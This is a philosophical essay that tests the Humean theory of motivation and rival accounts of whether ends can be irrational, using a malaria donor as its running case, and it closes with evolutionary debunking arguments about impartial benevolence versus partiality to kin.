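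The connection between desire and motivation may also be looser than Humeans think. People with clinical depression sometimes report that they strongly want to do something but have no motivation to do it. Humeans answer that the motivation is there but too weak to notice, because people can be unaware of their motives or misjudge how strong they are. This is plausible, but if Humeans can always appeal to an unnoticed motive, nothing about the donor or anyone else could count against their theory.

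Sinhababu's version is easier to test because it predicts what people feel as well as what they do. If the donor gave for years but felt no pleasure on hearing that malaria deaths had fallen and no displeasure on hearing that they had risen, it would be hard to argue that the donor wanted children to survive.

Smith's argument also doesn't refute the reasoning thesis. It shows at most that the donor had a desire when setting up the payment, not where the desire came from. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply to Smith, argued that his paper missed the central issue between the two sides and did not settle it in the Humeans' favor. Smith accepted something close to this a year later. When someone believes that it is raining, and that if it is raining the match is off, these beliefs rationally lead to the belief that the match is off. They don't motivate it, since nobody comes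 to believe it in order to achieve something. Smith says a belief might rationally lead to a desire in the same way, if a rule of reason connected them. Whether any such rules exist is a separate question.

### Nagel on other people and one's future self

Thomas Nagel argued for a rule of this kind in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He accepts that a desire lies behind every intentional action. But some desires, like hunger, come to people without deliberation, while others result from it. Nagel thinks that deliberation can produce a desire without starting from one.

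His main argument compares concern for others with prudence. Suppose a woman feels fine today but knows that she will have a terrible toothache next month unless she sees a dentist now. She has a reason to go, whether or not she now wants to prevent the pain, because next month will be as real as today. If the pain didn't matter to her now, she would be treating her future self as less than real. According to Nagel, someone who thinks only their own pain gives them a reason to act makes a similar mistake about other people. Each of us is one person among many who are equally real, so if the woman's own pain gives her a reason to prevent it, other people's pain does too.

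A Humean can reply that prudent people have a present desire for their own future good. Hume lists a general appetite for good among the calm passions, and this appetite would explain the trip to the dentist without any rule of reason. A critic could also accept what Nagel says about the toothache but not what he says about other people, because the woman will feel the toothache herself, whereas the donor will never feel a Nigerian child's fever. Nagel has to show that it makes no difference whose pain it is, which someone who doesn't care about strangers denies. His argument still shows that a critic who calls prudence rational and altruism irrational needs to explain the difference.

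Nagel also thinks that desire can't fully explain even selfish actions. Finlay's *Motivation to the Means* discusses Nagel's example of a thirsty person who puts a coin in a vending machine. Thirst makes people want to drink, but it is not obvious why it should make them want to put coins in slots. Saying that human minds happen to work this way doesn't explain it, because we can imagine people whom thirst and a belief about the machine moved to do something that would never get them a drink. Their behavior would make no sense, while putting in the coin does. Nagel and others conclude that rational people take the means to their ends because they recognize that they ought to. If reason must play this part even in buying a soda, it could also move people to help strangers.

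Finlay answers that there is no gap between wanting a drink and being moved to get one. On this view, to desire an end is to be motivated to bring it about, and this motivation consists in mental activity aimed at that end. So anyone who really wants a soda is already motivated to do whatever they believe will get it. If this is right, a donor who wants children to survive needs no extra push from reason to pay for nets. Finlay's view doesn't settle how the donor came to want children to survive.

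### A film about textile workers

The philosopher Stephen Darwall describes a case much like the donor's in *Impartial Reason* (1983). Roberta grew up comfortably in a small town and knew only vaguely that poverty existed. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the southern United States, who suffer from brown lung disease and low wages and whose employers use violence to keep out unions. The film shocks her, and when someone suggests a boycott in the discussion afterwards, she decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets. Darwall thinks she needed no earlier desire to relieve suffering. She became vividly aware of the workers' situation, took it as a reason to help, and formed a new desire as a result.

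Sinhababu thinks Roberta's shock shows otherwise. People feel dismay when they learn something they are averse to is more common than they had thought, so her reaction is evidence that she was averse to other people's suffering before she saw the film. Darwall objects that people who want something think about it and look for ways to get it, and Roberta had never done this. Sinhababu compares her aversion with his own desire that no harm come to his mother, which is very strong but rarely on his mind because he believes she is safe. If he learned she was in danger, he would think about little else.

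Darwall also doubts that Roberta saw the workers' suffering as an opportunity to satisfy an old desire to relieve suffering. Sinhababu agrees that this would be an odd description of her. Someone with Roberta's aversion wants people not to suffer, and will be just as satisfied if others end the suffering.

Sinhababu then imagines a man called Pinkerton, who dislikes working-class people and enjoys seeing them humiliated. He watches the same film, understands the workers' situation just as well, and looks for a summer job helping the employers break the union. The film moves him and Roberta in opposite directions because they want different things. This is a good argument against the idea that vivid awareness is enough to move someone. But an opponent of Hume can say that Pinkerton lacks the ability to see other people's suffering as a reason, rather than lacking a desire, and Sinhababu admits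 that the example alone doesn't rule this out.

Thomas Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), describes cases in which people seem to act without any desire. Someone who has to tell a friend bad news would say they have no desire to do it, and Scanlon thinks that seeing a reason to do it is enough. Sinhababu answers that "desire" in this everyday sense means only positive desire. The person is averse to keeping the news from the friend, and this outweighs an aversion to upsetting the friend. This also explains why the task is unpleasant, which Scanlon's account doesn't explain as easily. Many people who feel that they have to give are probably in the same position. They don't look forward to giving, but they would feel worse if they stopped.

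Scanlon also describes the head of a philosophy department who makes a decision without considering how it will affect his own interests. He treats them as irrelevant rather than outweighed, which suggests that deliberation is more than a contest between desires. Sinhababu thinks the man has a strong aversion to letting his own interests decide such matters, and knows this about himself, so he doesn't bother to weigh something he won't act on. Similarly, a donor who has pledged a tenth of their income may give $500 each month without asking what else it could buy.

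Sinhababu's general argument is that the Humean theory is simpler. Everyone agrees that hunger, thirst and lust move people as desires do. If desires can also explain Roberta and the department head, there is no need to suppose that people have another kind of motive. But simplicity matters only if the explanations are equally good, and some Humean explanations depend on desires that nobody had noticed until the explanation required them. The emotions that people like Roberta feel are the best evidence that they had those desires.

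### How an argument moves the donor

On the Humean account, the donor had an aversion to children's deaths long before reading Singer. Like Roberta's aversion to suffering, it had little effect, because the donor knew only vaguely that children die of malaria and didn't know that an ordinary person could prevent these deaths. Singer's essay and a charity's estimates convinced the donor that a few thousand dollars would save a child's life. Singer's example of the drowning child also strengthened the aversion by making a stranger's death easy to picture.

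The donor may also have wanted not to be unfair or inconsistent, which would explain how an argument with no new facts could have an effect. If the donor does not want to treat two children differently without a good reason, then discovering that distance is not a good reason is like discovering that a glass contains petrol.

Rationalists are philosophers who think that reason can give people new ends. On their account, the donor saw that the child in Borno was as real as the child in the pond, accepted that either child's need was a reason to help, and therefore came to want to help. They see the donor's discomfort at the thought of doing nothing as a result of accepting that reason, not a sign of an older desire.

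The two accounts are hard to tell apart by observation, since both predict that the donor will feel bad and then give. They differ over people who follow Singer's argument, find no flaw in it and still don't care. A Humean will say that these people lack a desire the donor has, and that their reasoning may be faultless. A rationalist who thinks reason requires concern for strangers has to say that they are failing to respond to a reason they have accepted. Some people do agree with Singer and give nothing, but this doesn't show which account is right, because people also fail to take means they know are necessary to their own ends.

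Hume says that a man who finds he lacks some good motive that most people have may hate himself for it. He may then do what the motive would have led him to do, either to acquire it by practice or to hide from himself that he lacks it. The motive version is right about someone who gives for this reason. He is responding to an argument about duty, but at first he is not giving because he wants the children's good.

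### Whose desire it is and what it is for

The Humean theory can seem to support the motive version. If everyone who gives does so because they want to, they may seem to be really pleasing themselves. Some people think psychological egoism, the view that people always aim ultimately at their own good, follows from the fact that everyone acts on their own desires.

It doesn't follow, because a desire that belongs to one person can be for another person's good. Sinhababu's desire that his mother be safe is his own, but it is about her. Finlay notes that someone can want the Chicago Cubs to win the World Series without being part of what they want. Hume thought that people often knowingly act against their own interest. Not all his examples are admirable. He says that an injury can make him want his enemy to suffer, with no thought of advantage to himself, and revenge of this kind is no more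 selfish than benevolence.

A more careful egoist will say that people help others for the pleasure it brings. The objection is that saving a stranger pleases only someone who wants the stranger to live. Sinhababu's account of desire strengthens this objection, because it holds that pleasure comes from getting closer to something one already wants.

The Humean theory creates a problem for the motive version. On this theory, anyone who gives willingly has a desire that they believe giving will serve. The critic has to show that this desire is for something other than the strangers' good, or that giving doesn't serve it. The critic can't show either from the desire's evolutionary history, since sympathy that spread because it helped relatives can still be sympathy for a child in Borno.

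The theory implies that every donor wants something, but not that every donor is an altruist, since some want admiration. Nor does it show that every gift fits the giver's settled aims. Sinhababu explains weakness of will by vivid images. At 2 a.m. he knows he should go to bed because he wants to attend a workshop in the morning, but he keeps watching television because he can see it and can't see the workshop. Unlike the donor's regular payment, a gift prompted by a photograph of a starving child could be weak-willed in the same way. Someone who had decided to save for their daughter's education might give and regret it the next day.

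The motive version is even weaker if the rationalists are right that reasoning can create new desires, because people could then want things beyond the concerns that selection favored.

### What moves people and what they have reason to do

Holton illustrates Smith's distinction between normative and motivating reasons with a drunk man who is standing on someone's foot. The man has a normative reason to get off, a consideration that counts in favor of doing so, because he is causing pain. He stays because he wants to hurt the other person, and that is his motivating reason, the one that actually moves him. The Humean theory of motivation is about what moves people. It is different from the Humean view of reasons, which claims that people have reason to do only what serves their desires.

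Many people who hold the first theory are drawn to the second. *What's Special about Humeanism* explains why. Reasons should be able to move people, and if they depend on desires, it is obvious how they do so. But one can accept the first theory without the second. Smith argues that even if only desires are motives, a rule of reason could still require people to have certain desires. If such a rule required concern for strangers, the neighbor who cares nothing for them would have no motive to give, and he would be irrational to lack one.

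Someone can also have a reason to give, even on the Humean view of reasons, without having any motive to do so. Holton notes that people may not realize that an action would satisfy one of their desires. Suppose another neighbor would be very glad to save a child's life for a few thousand dollars but assumes that charities waste whatever they get. On the Humean view, he already has a reason to give to malaria prevention, and a page of figures might be enough to move him. The same page would not move the neighbor who doesn't care.

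## Whether an end can itself be irrational

The donor can be defended by saying that rationality applies only to means, but this defence works only if no end is irrational in itself (the strong claim). If some ends are irrational in themselves, a critic could argue that it is irrational to want the good of strangers, and a supporter of effective altruism could argue that it is irrational not to care about them.

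Hume's remark about preferring the world's destruction to a scratched finger shows how much the strong claim allows. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines someone with this preference who has a doomsday machine, knows all the facts and is thinking clearly. According to the strong claim, it would be rational for this person to switch the machine on.

### Hume's reason for exempting ends

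Hume exempts ends from rational criticism because passions, unlike beliefs, can't be true or false. But intentions and actions can't be true or false either, so on his view the only fault in choosing useless means is the false belief behind the choice. He even says it is not contrary to reason to knowingly prefer a lesser good for oneself to a greater one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a case from the philosopher John Broome to test Hume's view. A man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only through the open window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. The man is plainly irrational, but none of his beliefs is false, so on Hume's view there is no fault in his reasoning. Many philosophers therefore read Hume as a skeptic about practical reason, who thought that reason judges neither ends nor means.

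Emotions raise a similar problem. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, point out that it is irrational to fear something one knows to be harmless. The belief that it is harmless is true, so it can't be what makes the fear irrational.

Supporters of effective altruism presumably want to be able to call the man on the windowsill irrational, along with a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible but never gets around to switching to a better charity. To do so, they have to accept that an intention can be irrational without being false, so they can't use Hume's argument to show that ends can't be irrational.

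They can still defend the strong claim by saying that rationality is coherence, and that any end can belong to a coherent set. Philosophers such as David Gauthier and James Dreier have held that practical rationality consists entirely in fitting means to ends. According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, this view used to be common, but most recent writers add other requirements, such as intending to do what one believes one ought to do. These additions make little difference to the strong claim, because they don't require the belief that one ought to help strangers.

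### Bernard Williams on reasons

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument for tying reasons to what a person already cares about. In "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), he claims that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from their present motives could lead them to do it. These motives include loyalties, projects, emotional habits and moral views as well as appetites.

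Williams starts from the idea that a reason must be able to explain why someone acts. A reason connected to nothing a person cares about could move them only if they came to believe in it and the belief gave them a new motive. He sees no way for them to reason their way to that motive if nothing they already care about leads to it. He concludes that such "external" reasons don't exist, and that people who tell others they have one are usually just trying to pressure them.

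His example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen's family says he has a reason to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. Owen has no desire to be a soldier and hates everything about military life. If deliberation wouldn't change this, he has no reason to enlist, whatever the family tradition.

The fitness version of the evolutionary objection resembles the family's argument. On the fitness version, people should take a goal from what made their ancestors successful, whether or not anything they care about leads to it. If Williams is right, a donor with no motive that leads to genetic fitness has no reason to pursue it.

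The view also limits what one can say to the neighbor who cares nothing for strangers. He might still have a reason to give without knowing it. Perhaps he wants to be a decent person and has never thought about what that involves. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who intends to respect a friend's privacy and so decides to knock before entering. Knocking is part of respecting the friend's privacy, not a means of producing respect. The neighbor could similarly conclude that being decent includes helping people in great need. But if he has no motive of this kind, he has no reason to give, and one can't truthfully say that he is ignoring one. Williams thought one could still call such a person selfish or cruel.

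The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard replied in 1986 that this depends on what counts as sound deliberation. Everyone can agree that reasons must be able to move people insofar as they are rational. If being rational includes recognizing that other people's pain matters, as Nagel believed, then deliberation could lead anyone to care about strangers, and the neighbor would have a reason to help. Williams's conclusion follows only if rationality doesn't include this, which is what he and Nagel disagree about, so his argument can't settle whether ends are open to rational criticism.

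### Pain on a Tuesday

Parfit tried to show that an end can itself be irrational by describing a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains as most people do, except those that will occur on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonizing operation next Tuesday over a mild one next Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the one who will suffer, and that Tuesday is just a name on a calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

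Since the man has no false beliefs, Hume couldn't criticize his preference. Parfit calls it irrational because all that favors the worse pain is that it will be on a Tuesday, and that is no reason to prefer it.

Parfit thinks a desire can be odd without being irrational. If one person loves cold showers and another hates them, neither is making a mistake. He even defends a whim of Nagel's, the desire for there to be parsley on the moon. But he criticizes wanting something that is in no way worth wanting, or distinguishing between equally bad pains by something that doesn't affect how bad they are.

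Parfit allows that someone could defend choosing the worse of two pains, for example as a penance or as a way to become tougher. The man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays has no such defense. Parfit also compares him with people who care less about pain the further off it is. Many writers call this common attitude irrational, but the concern at least varies with how far off the pain is. It would be harder to defend caring equally about every day of the coming year and half as much about every day after that. Someone with this attitude would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months over two weeks of pain in 11 months, just because the longer pain was more than a year away.

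### Altruism within a mile

In Parfit's other example, a man cares greatly about everyone who lives less than a mile from his home and very little about anyone further away. He gives generously when a flood hits people within the mile, but gives nothing when it hits people a mile and a quarter away. He does this because he cares much less about the second group, not because he adopted a rule to limit his giving.

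Parfit calls this pattern irrational too, because the man helps only people within a mile, though victims farther away suffer just as much and differ only in where they are. He doesn't extend the charge to the neighbor who gives nothing. Having no concern for others, he says, is deplorable but may not be irrational. Nor does he think it irrational to care equally about everyone, or to care more about one's own community.

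The more generous man is criticized for being inconsistent, which may seem unfair. He already treats a stranger's suffering as a reason to help, but ignores the same reason when the stranger is a quarter of a mile further away. The neighbor doesn't treat it as a reason at all. Parfit leaves open whether concern for others is rationally required. If it is, the neighbor is irrational as well.

### Kin and compatriots

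Most people who favor their relatives can justify doing so better than the man whose concern for others depends on whether they are within a mile of him. A mother whose son moves 2,000 miles away doesn't care about him any less. She can explain that she cares more about him than about other people's sons because she raised him, he relies on her and they love each other. These facts concern their relationship rather than distance, and they would be just as true if he were adopted.

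Favoring kin would be more like the mile if it depended on genealogy alone. Suppose a man who has never met any of his second or third cousins would sell his house to save a second cousin but would not spend a dollar on a third. Since he has no history with either, it is hard to see what reason he could give for drawing the line there. Hamilton's rule might explain a tendency to favor closer relatives, but it would not justify the line.

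Partiality to compatriots is a harder case, because it depends on which side of a border someone lives. Suppose a man in El Paso, Texas, gives to flood victims in Maine but not to flood victims in Ciudad Juárez, which he can see across the river. He can say that he and the people in Maine pay taxes to the same government, live under the same laws and have promised one another certain kinds of help. These ties are a good reason for him to care more about their pensions and schools, but it is less clear why they should make him care much less whether a child in Juárez drowns.

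One can test such a person's concern by asking whether he would stop caring about a village if two governments redrew the border overnight and put it on the other side. If he would, he is like the Tuesday man. Most people would go on caring for years, which suggests that they care about a shared history and not about the border itself.

Showing that partiality isn't arbitrary doesn't settle how strong it should be. The mother's relationship with her son can be a good reason to save him before a stranger's child without being a good reason to prefer his second vacation to the stranger's life. Parfit's argument therefore allows a wide range of attitudes, from strict impartiality to strong loyalty, and the donor's is among them. Giving exactly a tenth is a policy for limiting how much to give. It doesn't draw an arbitrary line between people, because the donor doesn't think that the children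 a larger gift would have saved matter less.

### Sharon Street's defense of the eccentric

The philosopher Sharon Street argues in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) that Parfit's Tuesday man seems irrational only because people don't imagine him in enough detail. Street is a constructivist about reasons: she thinks a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's own values. On her view, someone whose values are strange but perfectly coherent has reason to act on them. She calls such people ideally coherent eccentrics.

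*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes two ways Street fills in the story. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight, as they seem to in Parfit's version. He spends Monday arranging for agony on Tuesday, then spends Tuesday trying to escape it, almost as if a different person took over his body every Tuesday.

In the other version of the case, he is indifferent to Tuesday pain even while he feels it. Street calls this man Indy and suggests that an unusual evolutionary history might have made him this way. On Tuesdays, Indy notices pain but stays calm, like a monk walking on hot coals. If the pain doesn't distress him, his choice of a Tuesday operation looks sensible.

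The reply to Street is that Indy differs from the man Parfit had in mind. Indy's pain feels different on Tuesdays, so he may be choosing the day on which he will suffer less. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell that it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him. A fair test would keep the day from changing how much he suffers. Suppose a machine could give Indy the complete experience of intense suffering on Tuesday, if necessary by making him believe that it was Wednesday, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

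This is a good objection to Street's example but not to her general view. She could accept that a man who chose the machine on Tuesday would be very strange, and still ask what makes him irrational if the choice fits everything else he values. Parfit answers that the day of the week gives him no reason for the choice, whatever he values. Street denies that there are any truths about reasons that hold whatever a person values. Parfit later argued that if there are no such truths, nothing matters. *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2016) collects replies from philosophers he criticized, including Street and Michael Smith.

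The philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula brings out an unwelcome consequence of Street's view. This Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer, so on Street's view he has reason to torture them. A reader commenting on exapologist's blog post *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013) reports part of Street's answer, which is to separate moral reasons from what a person has reason to do overall. People could then call Caligula's conduct immoral even though he has no reason to stop. Under the strong claim, Singer can say the same about the neighbor.

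Street thinks most people share many reasons because they share a human nature. The blogger suggests a stronger version, that selection gave the human species certain basic values and all humans have reasons that follow from them. If sympathy is one of these values, even the neighbor might have a reason to help. But it is hard to see why a value typical of a species should bind a member who doesn't have it. Defenders of the fitness version face the same difficulty when they argue from what selection shaped humans to do.

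### Smith on what one would want

Michael Smith's account of reasons is a compromise between Parfit's and Street's. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he says that a person has reason to do what they would want if fully rational. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and a coherent and unified set of desires.

The idealized self is an adviser, not a model to copy. Smith discusses a squash player who is so angry after losing that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. If he were fully rational, he would walk over and shake hands. But in his actual state, walking over would probably end in violence, so his rational self would want him to leave the court.

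We can use Smith's test to criticize ends as well as means. Suppose a woman wants to save any child she sees drowning, wants to be fair, and cares nothing about children who die out of sight. If she looked for general principles behind her desires, she might find that her indifference to distant children did not fit the rest. She would probably come to care more about them. She could also make her desires coherent by caring less about drowning children, but if her desire to save them is stronger and fits better with the rest, she has more reason to keep it.

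It is harder to know what the test implies for the neighbor, who starts with no concern for strangers. Smith thinks that all fully rational people would end up with the same desires about what to do in given circumstances, and that reasons of the kind we ordinarily talk about exist only if they would. If they would all want to help strangers in great need, the neighbor has a reason to give. Street uses her eccentrics to argue that fully rational people wouldn't all agree, because two people who start with different values can both become coherent and still have different values.

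Parfit had already raised a problem for views like Smith's. Their defenders may say that nobody who was thinking clearly would prefer the world's destruction to a scratched finger. If "thinking clearly" means, in part, not having such preferences, they have admitted that some ends are irrational in themselves. If it doesn't, they are predicting what people would prefer if they thought clearly, and nobody can check that prediction. Even if the prediction were correct, Parfit says, it would not explain what was wrong with the preference.

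### Whether judging means requires judging ends

Korsgaard also argues against the strong claim. In "The Normativity of Instrumental Reason" (1997), she holds that people who accept a requirement to take the means to their ends must also accept requirements on which ends to adopt.

Her example is Howard, who will die young unless he has a course of injections. He is terrified of needles and refuses. We want to say that he is failing to take the means to his end of living longer. But if a person's end is just whatever he wants most when he acts, Howard's end is to avoid needles, and he is achieving it. On this view nobody could fail to take the means to their end, because whatever they did would reveal a different end. To say that Howard is irrational, we have to say that living longer has some authority over him even when his fear is stronger.

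Korsgaard thinks this authority comes from the person. People simply find themselves wanting things, but willing an end means committing oneself to it, as if passing a law for oneself. Someone who does this must think there is a reason to pursue the end. So the rule about means is binding only if people can also judge that some ends are worth pursuing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia credits R. Jay Wallace with the objection that people sometimes intend things they see no good in. Someone might set out to do something out of spite or compulsion while thinking it worthless, and still be irrational for failing to take the means to it. Korsgaard's account does not explain why, because this person never endorsed the end. She also argues that someone who never followed through on any end would not really be an agent. But this explains only why people must usually take the means to their ends, not why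 the donor must set up a bank payment this month.

Donald Hubin, who defends a Humean view, replied in "The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality" (2001) that Korsgaard and others misunderstand what Humeans are doing. Humeans evaluate an action from the agent's own point of view, which is set by what the agent most deeply cares about. They do not claim that people ought, all things considered, to satisfy their desires, which would indeed be a principle about ends. Hubin accepts that nothing further justifies the agent's point of view, since every theory has to stop justifying somewhere.

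Dreier thinks that the rule about means is special because a person must already follow it in order to respond to reasons at all. He adapts a puzzle by Lewis Carroll in which a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but won't draw the conclusion. Adding the rule of inference as another premise doesn't help, because the tortoise won't apply that either. Similarly, a donor might intend to give, know that only a bank payment will work, and see no reason to set one up. Telling the donor to adopt a further end, such as being rational, would be useless, because the donor wouldn't take the means to that end either. Dreier concludes that "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons."

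People may need the ability to fit means to ends before they can act on any reason, but it doesn't follow that all reasons come from their ends. Similarly, people need to be able to draw inferences before they can respond to evidence, but this doesn't show that evidence comes from inference. The neighbor could be able to fit means to ends and still overlook reasons that don't depend on what he wants.

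Korsgaard's argument also doesn't establish that people should help strangers. It shows at most that people must regard their ends as worth pursuing, and the neighbor can regard his golf that way. To reach the stronger conclusion, Korsgaard needs her further argument, taken from Kant, that anyone who values their own ends must value themselves as a human being, and must therefore value other human beings too. A critic can accept the first part and reject the second, as with Nagel's argument about the toothache.

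### Three people compared

Suppose the donor, the neighbor who cares nothing for strangers and a third man all know the relevant facts and choose suitable means to their ends. The third man wants only to spread his genes, so he donates to every sperm bank that will accept him.

| View | Donor | Neighbor | Man who aims at fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong claim (Dreier, Hubin) | Rational | Rational | Rational |
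| Bernard Williams | Has reason to give | Has no reason to give, unless something he cares about leads there | Has reason to donate sperm |
| Street | Has reason to give | Has no reason to give, if his values are coherent without it | Has reason to donate sperm |
| Smith | Has reason to give if the donor would still want to when fully rational | Has reason to give if all fully rational people would want to help | Has reason to go on only if he would still want to when fully rational |
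| Parfit | Rational | Deplorable but perhaps not irrational | Open to criticism if spreading genes is in no way worth wanting |
| Korsgaard | Rational | Irrational if her Kantian argument works | Rational at most while he treats others as ends |

A supporter who uses the strong claim to defend the donor has to accept that the neighbor and the man at the sperm bank are just as rational. A critic who accepts the claim can't call the donor irrational for neglecting genetic fitness, because under the claim people may pursue fitness but don't have to.

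A critic who rejects the strong claim gets little help from the other views. Parfit's principle is the most likely to count against an unusual end, but the donor's end easily satisfies it, because the donor wants children not to die, and most people would agree that this is worth wanting. The third man's end fits the principle less well. Children are worth wanting, but he will never meet his and doesn't care how their lives go, so all he wants is for more copies of certain genes to exist. Parfit might treat this as a harmless whim, like wanting parsley on the moon, but it would be much harder to defend if the man also chose to endure years of pain to produce a few more copies.

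The self-interest theory, Parfit's main target in that part of his book, holds that it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. The gift does count as irrational by this well-known standard if the $6,000 would have made the donor's own life better. But so does much of what the evolutionary critic approves of. A father who works a second job to pay for his daughter's education, knowing he would be happier without the job, is irrational in the same way. So is a woman who gives her brother a kidney, if she expects to be worse off. A critic who accepts these sacrifices but not the donor's has to explain, without appealing to self-interest, why a person may rationally give things up for a daughter or a brother but not for a stranger's child.

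## Whether evolution discredits impartial concern or partial concern

A critic who accepts a father's sacrifices for his daughter but not a donor's for a stranger's child may answer that people's own children obviously come first. Several philosophers reply that natural selection would have made this seem obvious whether or not it was true. If they are right, evolution gives people more reason to distrust the critic's preference for kin than the donor's concern for strangers.

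### How an origin can discredit a belief

Suppose a man is convinced that the leader of his cult is great, and then learns that the cult brainwashed him. The leader may be great all the same. But the man's conviction is no longer evidence of it, because the brainwashing would have convinced him in any case. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument:

1. Some process led people to hold a certain belief.
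2. The process does not track truth, meaning that it would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
3. So the fact that the belief seems right to people is no evidence that it is right.
4. So they should stop relying on it, unless they have other grounds for it.

The cult example comes from Kahane's *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014). Kahane stresses that such an argument can't show that a belief is false, but can only take away the believer's grounds for it. So, unlike Spencer's argument, it doesn't derive an "ought" from an "is."

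Evolutionary debunking arguments often target the belief that incest is wrong. Avoiding incest reduces genetic disorders, so selection would have favored disgust at it even if some cases did no harm. The ability to add evolved too, but this does not discredit arithmetic. Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) point out in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* that the ability would not have helped our ancestors survive if it had given them wrong answers. Nobody has shown that true moral beliefs helped in the same way.

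### Sidgwick's two principles

The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick left a problem that debunking might solve. Two principles seemed self-evident to him on careful reflection. According to rational egoism, a person's only reason to do anything is to make their own life go as well as possible. Universal benevolence requires each of us to regard anyone else's good as much as our own, except where that good is smaller, or where we are less sure what it is or whether we can bring it about.

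Egoism and universal benevolence conflict whenever helping others makes one's own life worse. If the donor would have been happier with a larger home than with the knowledge of having saved a child, egoism requires keeping the $6,000 and universal benevolence requires giving it. Sidgwick could find no way to decide between the two principles, a problem he called the dualism of practical reason, and concluded that it must be rational to follow either. According to a blog post by Hauskeller (2015), the dualism kept Sidgwick from saying that utilitarianism, the view that people ought to produce as much wellbeing as possible, is the only rational view of what to do.

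If Sidgwick was right, the donor and the neighbor who gives nothing are equally rational, and neither Singer nor the evolutionary critic can say otherwise. Parfit and the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp noticed a possibility he overlooked, that one's own good and other people's good both provide reasons, and either can outweigh the other in a given case. On that view it could be rational to give away a tenth and irrational to let a child drown to save one's shoes.

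### The case for impartiality

De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, tried to settle the conflict in favor of universal benevolence. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek is a philosopher at the University of Łódź in Poland. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A conviction that seems self-evident deserves trust only if natural selection, or some other process that does not track truth, doesn't explain it.
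2. Selection explains why people think they have reason to put themselves and their relatives first. Ancestors who thought so left more descendants.
3. Selection does not explain why anyone believes in universal benevolence. People who acted on it would have spent time and food on the survival of other people's children.
4. A better explanation is that reason led people to it. The ability to reason spread because it solved practical problems, but those who have it can't help discovering some truths that are of no use for survival.
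5. So egoism and partiality lose their support, and universal benevolence keeps its own.
6. So people have most reason to do what is impartially best.

Step 4 develops an idea from Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981), which he wrote partly to answer Wilson. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator because people who step onto it can't know in advance how far it will take them. Humans lived in groups before they could reason. Once they could, they had to defend their conduct to one another, and they couldn't persuade others by saying that it benefited themselves. They needed reasons the rest of the group could accept, and such reasons rarely apply only to the members of one group. The book's title refers to a remark by the historian W. E. H. Lecky, who thought concern for others had at first covered only the family, had then expanded to a class, a nation and all humanity, and would finally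 include animals.

In 1981 Singer doubted that ethics contained objective truths for reasoning to discover. By 2011, in the preface to a new edition, he was more open to the idea, and the 2012 argument depends on it. The fact that reasoning leads people to a conclusion does not show that the conclusion is true. Reasoning may not lead everyone to the same conclusion either, since Sidgwick reasoned carefully and arrived at two principles.

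The donor may not welcome this conclusion either. If everyone has most reason to do what is impartially best, then a donor who gives away $6,000 and spends part of the remaining $54,000 on vacations is not doing what they have most reason to do. The argument that favors the donor over the critic also favors someone who gives away half over the donor.

### Whether selection explains only one side

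Crisp objects that selection favors neither principle. We should expect it to produce people who care about themselves, their relatives and, to some extent, those they cooperate with. Someone who cared only about himself would be as odd a product of evolution as someone who cared equally about everybody. Kahane adds that a thorough egoist would probably have done badly in the small, close communities where our ancestors lived.

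Singer and de Lazari-Radek concede that selection does not favor egoism as such, but they think it favors something much closer to egoism than to universal benevolence. A man who saves his own life can go on to have more children and look after those he has, so serving his own interests usually helps his genes, whereas sacrificing those interests for strangers usually doesn't. This seems right, but they hardly need the point to answer the evolutionary critic of giving. That critic typically defends loyalty to kin, which Hamilton's rule predicts, rather than pure selfishness.

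Another objection is that some ordinary moral beliefs about relatives don't serve anyone's genes. Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, mentions the belief that one should give a large benefit to an old relative who can't have more children rather than a small benefit to a young one who can. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that universal benevolence also favors the larger benefit, so the example supports their view. If Hooker added that the old relative should come before a stranger who would benefit even more, they would answer that children learn morality from their parents and elders, who gain from teaching them to put family first.

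But if the interests of those who teach a belief can discredit it, they may discredit universal benevolence too. Alexander thought that people gain by urging others to be more generous than is good for the giver. Someone who preaches that everyone's good counts equally may therefore benefit, as long as he doesn't practice it much. Religions and rulers have also benefited from the idea that strangers are brothers. Step 3 covers only what would happen to people who acted on the principle, but many more people have professed it.

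The argument also relies on the claim that thinkers in Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism all reached universal benevolence, which would be surprising unless there were something to that principle. De Lazari-Radek and Singer count the Golden Rule as a similar principle, as Cofnas (2022) notes. But treating others as one would like to be treated is good advice for anyone who wants favors returned, which selection can explain. Crisp (2025) observes that these traditions mostly tie kindness to particular roles and to reciprocity. An egoist could also point out that many of them approve of some self-love.

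Kahane warns against trusting confident claims that evolution can't explain something, since philosophers' opinions on such questions tend to match the moral views they already hold. This is a fair warning to both sides. It is much clearer that selection favored partiality than that only reason could have produced the belief in universal benevolence.

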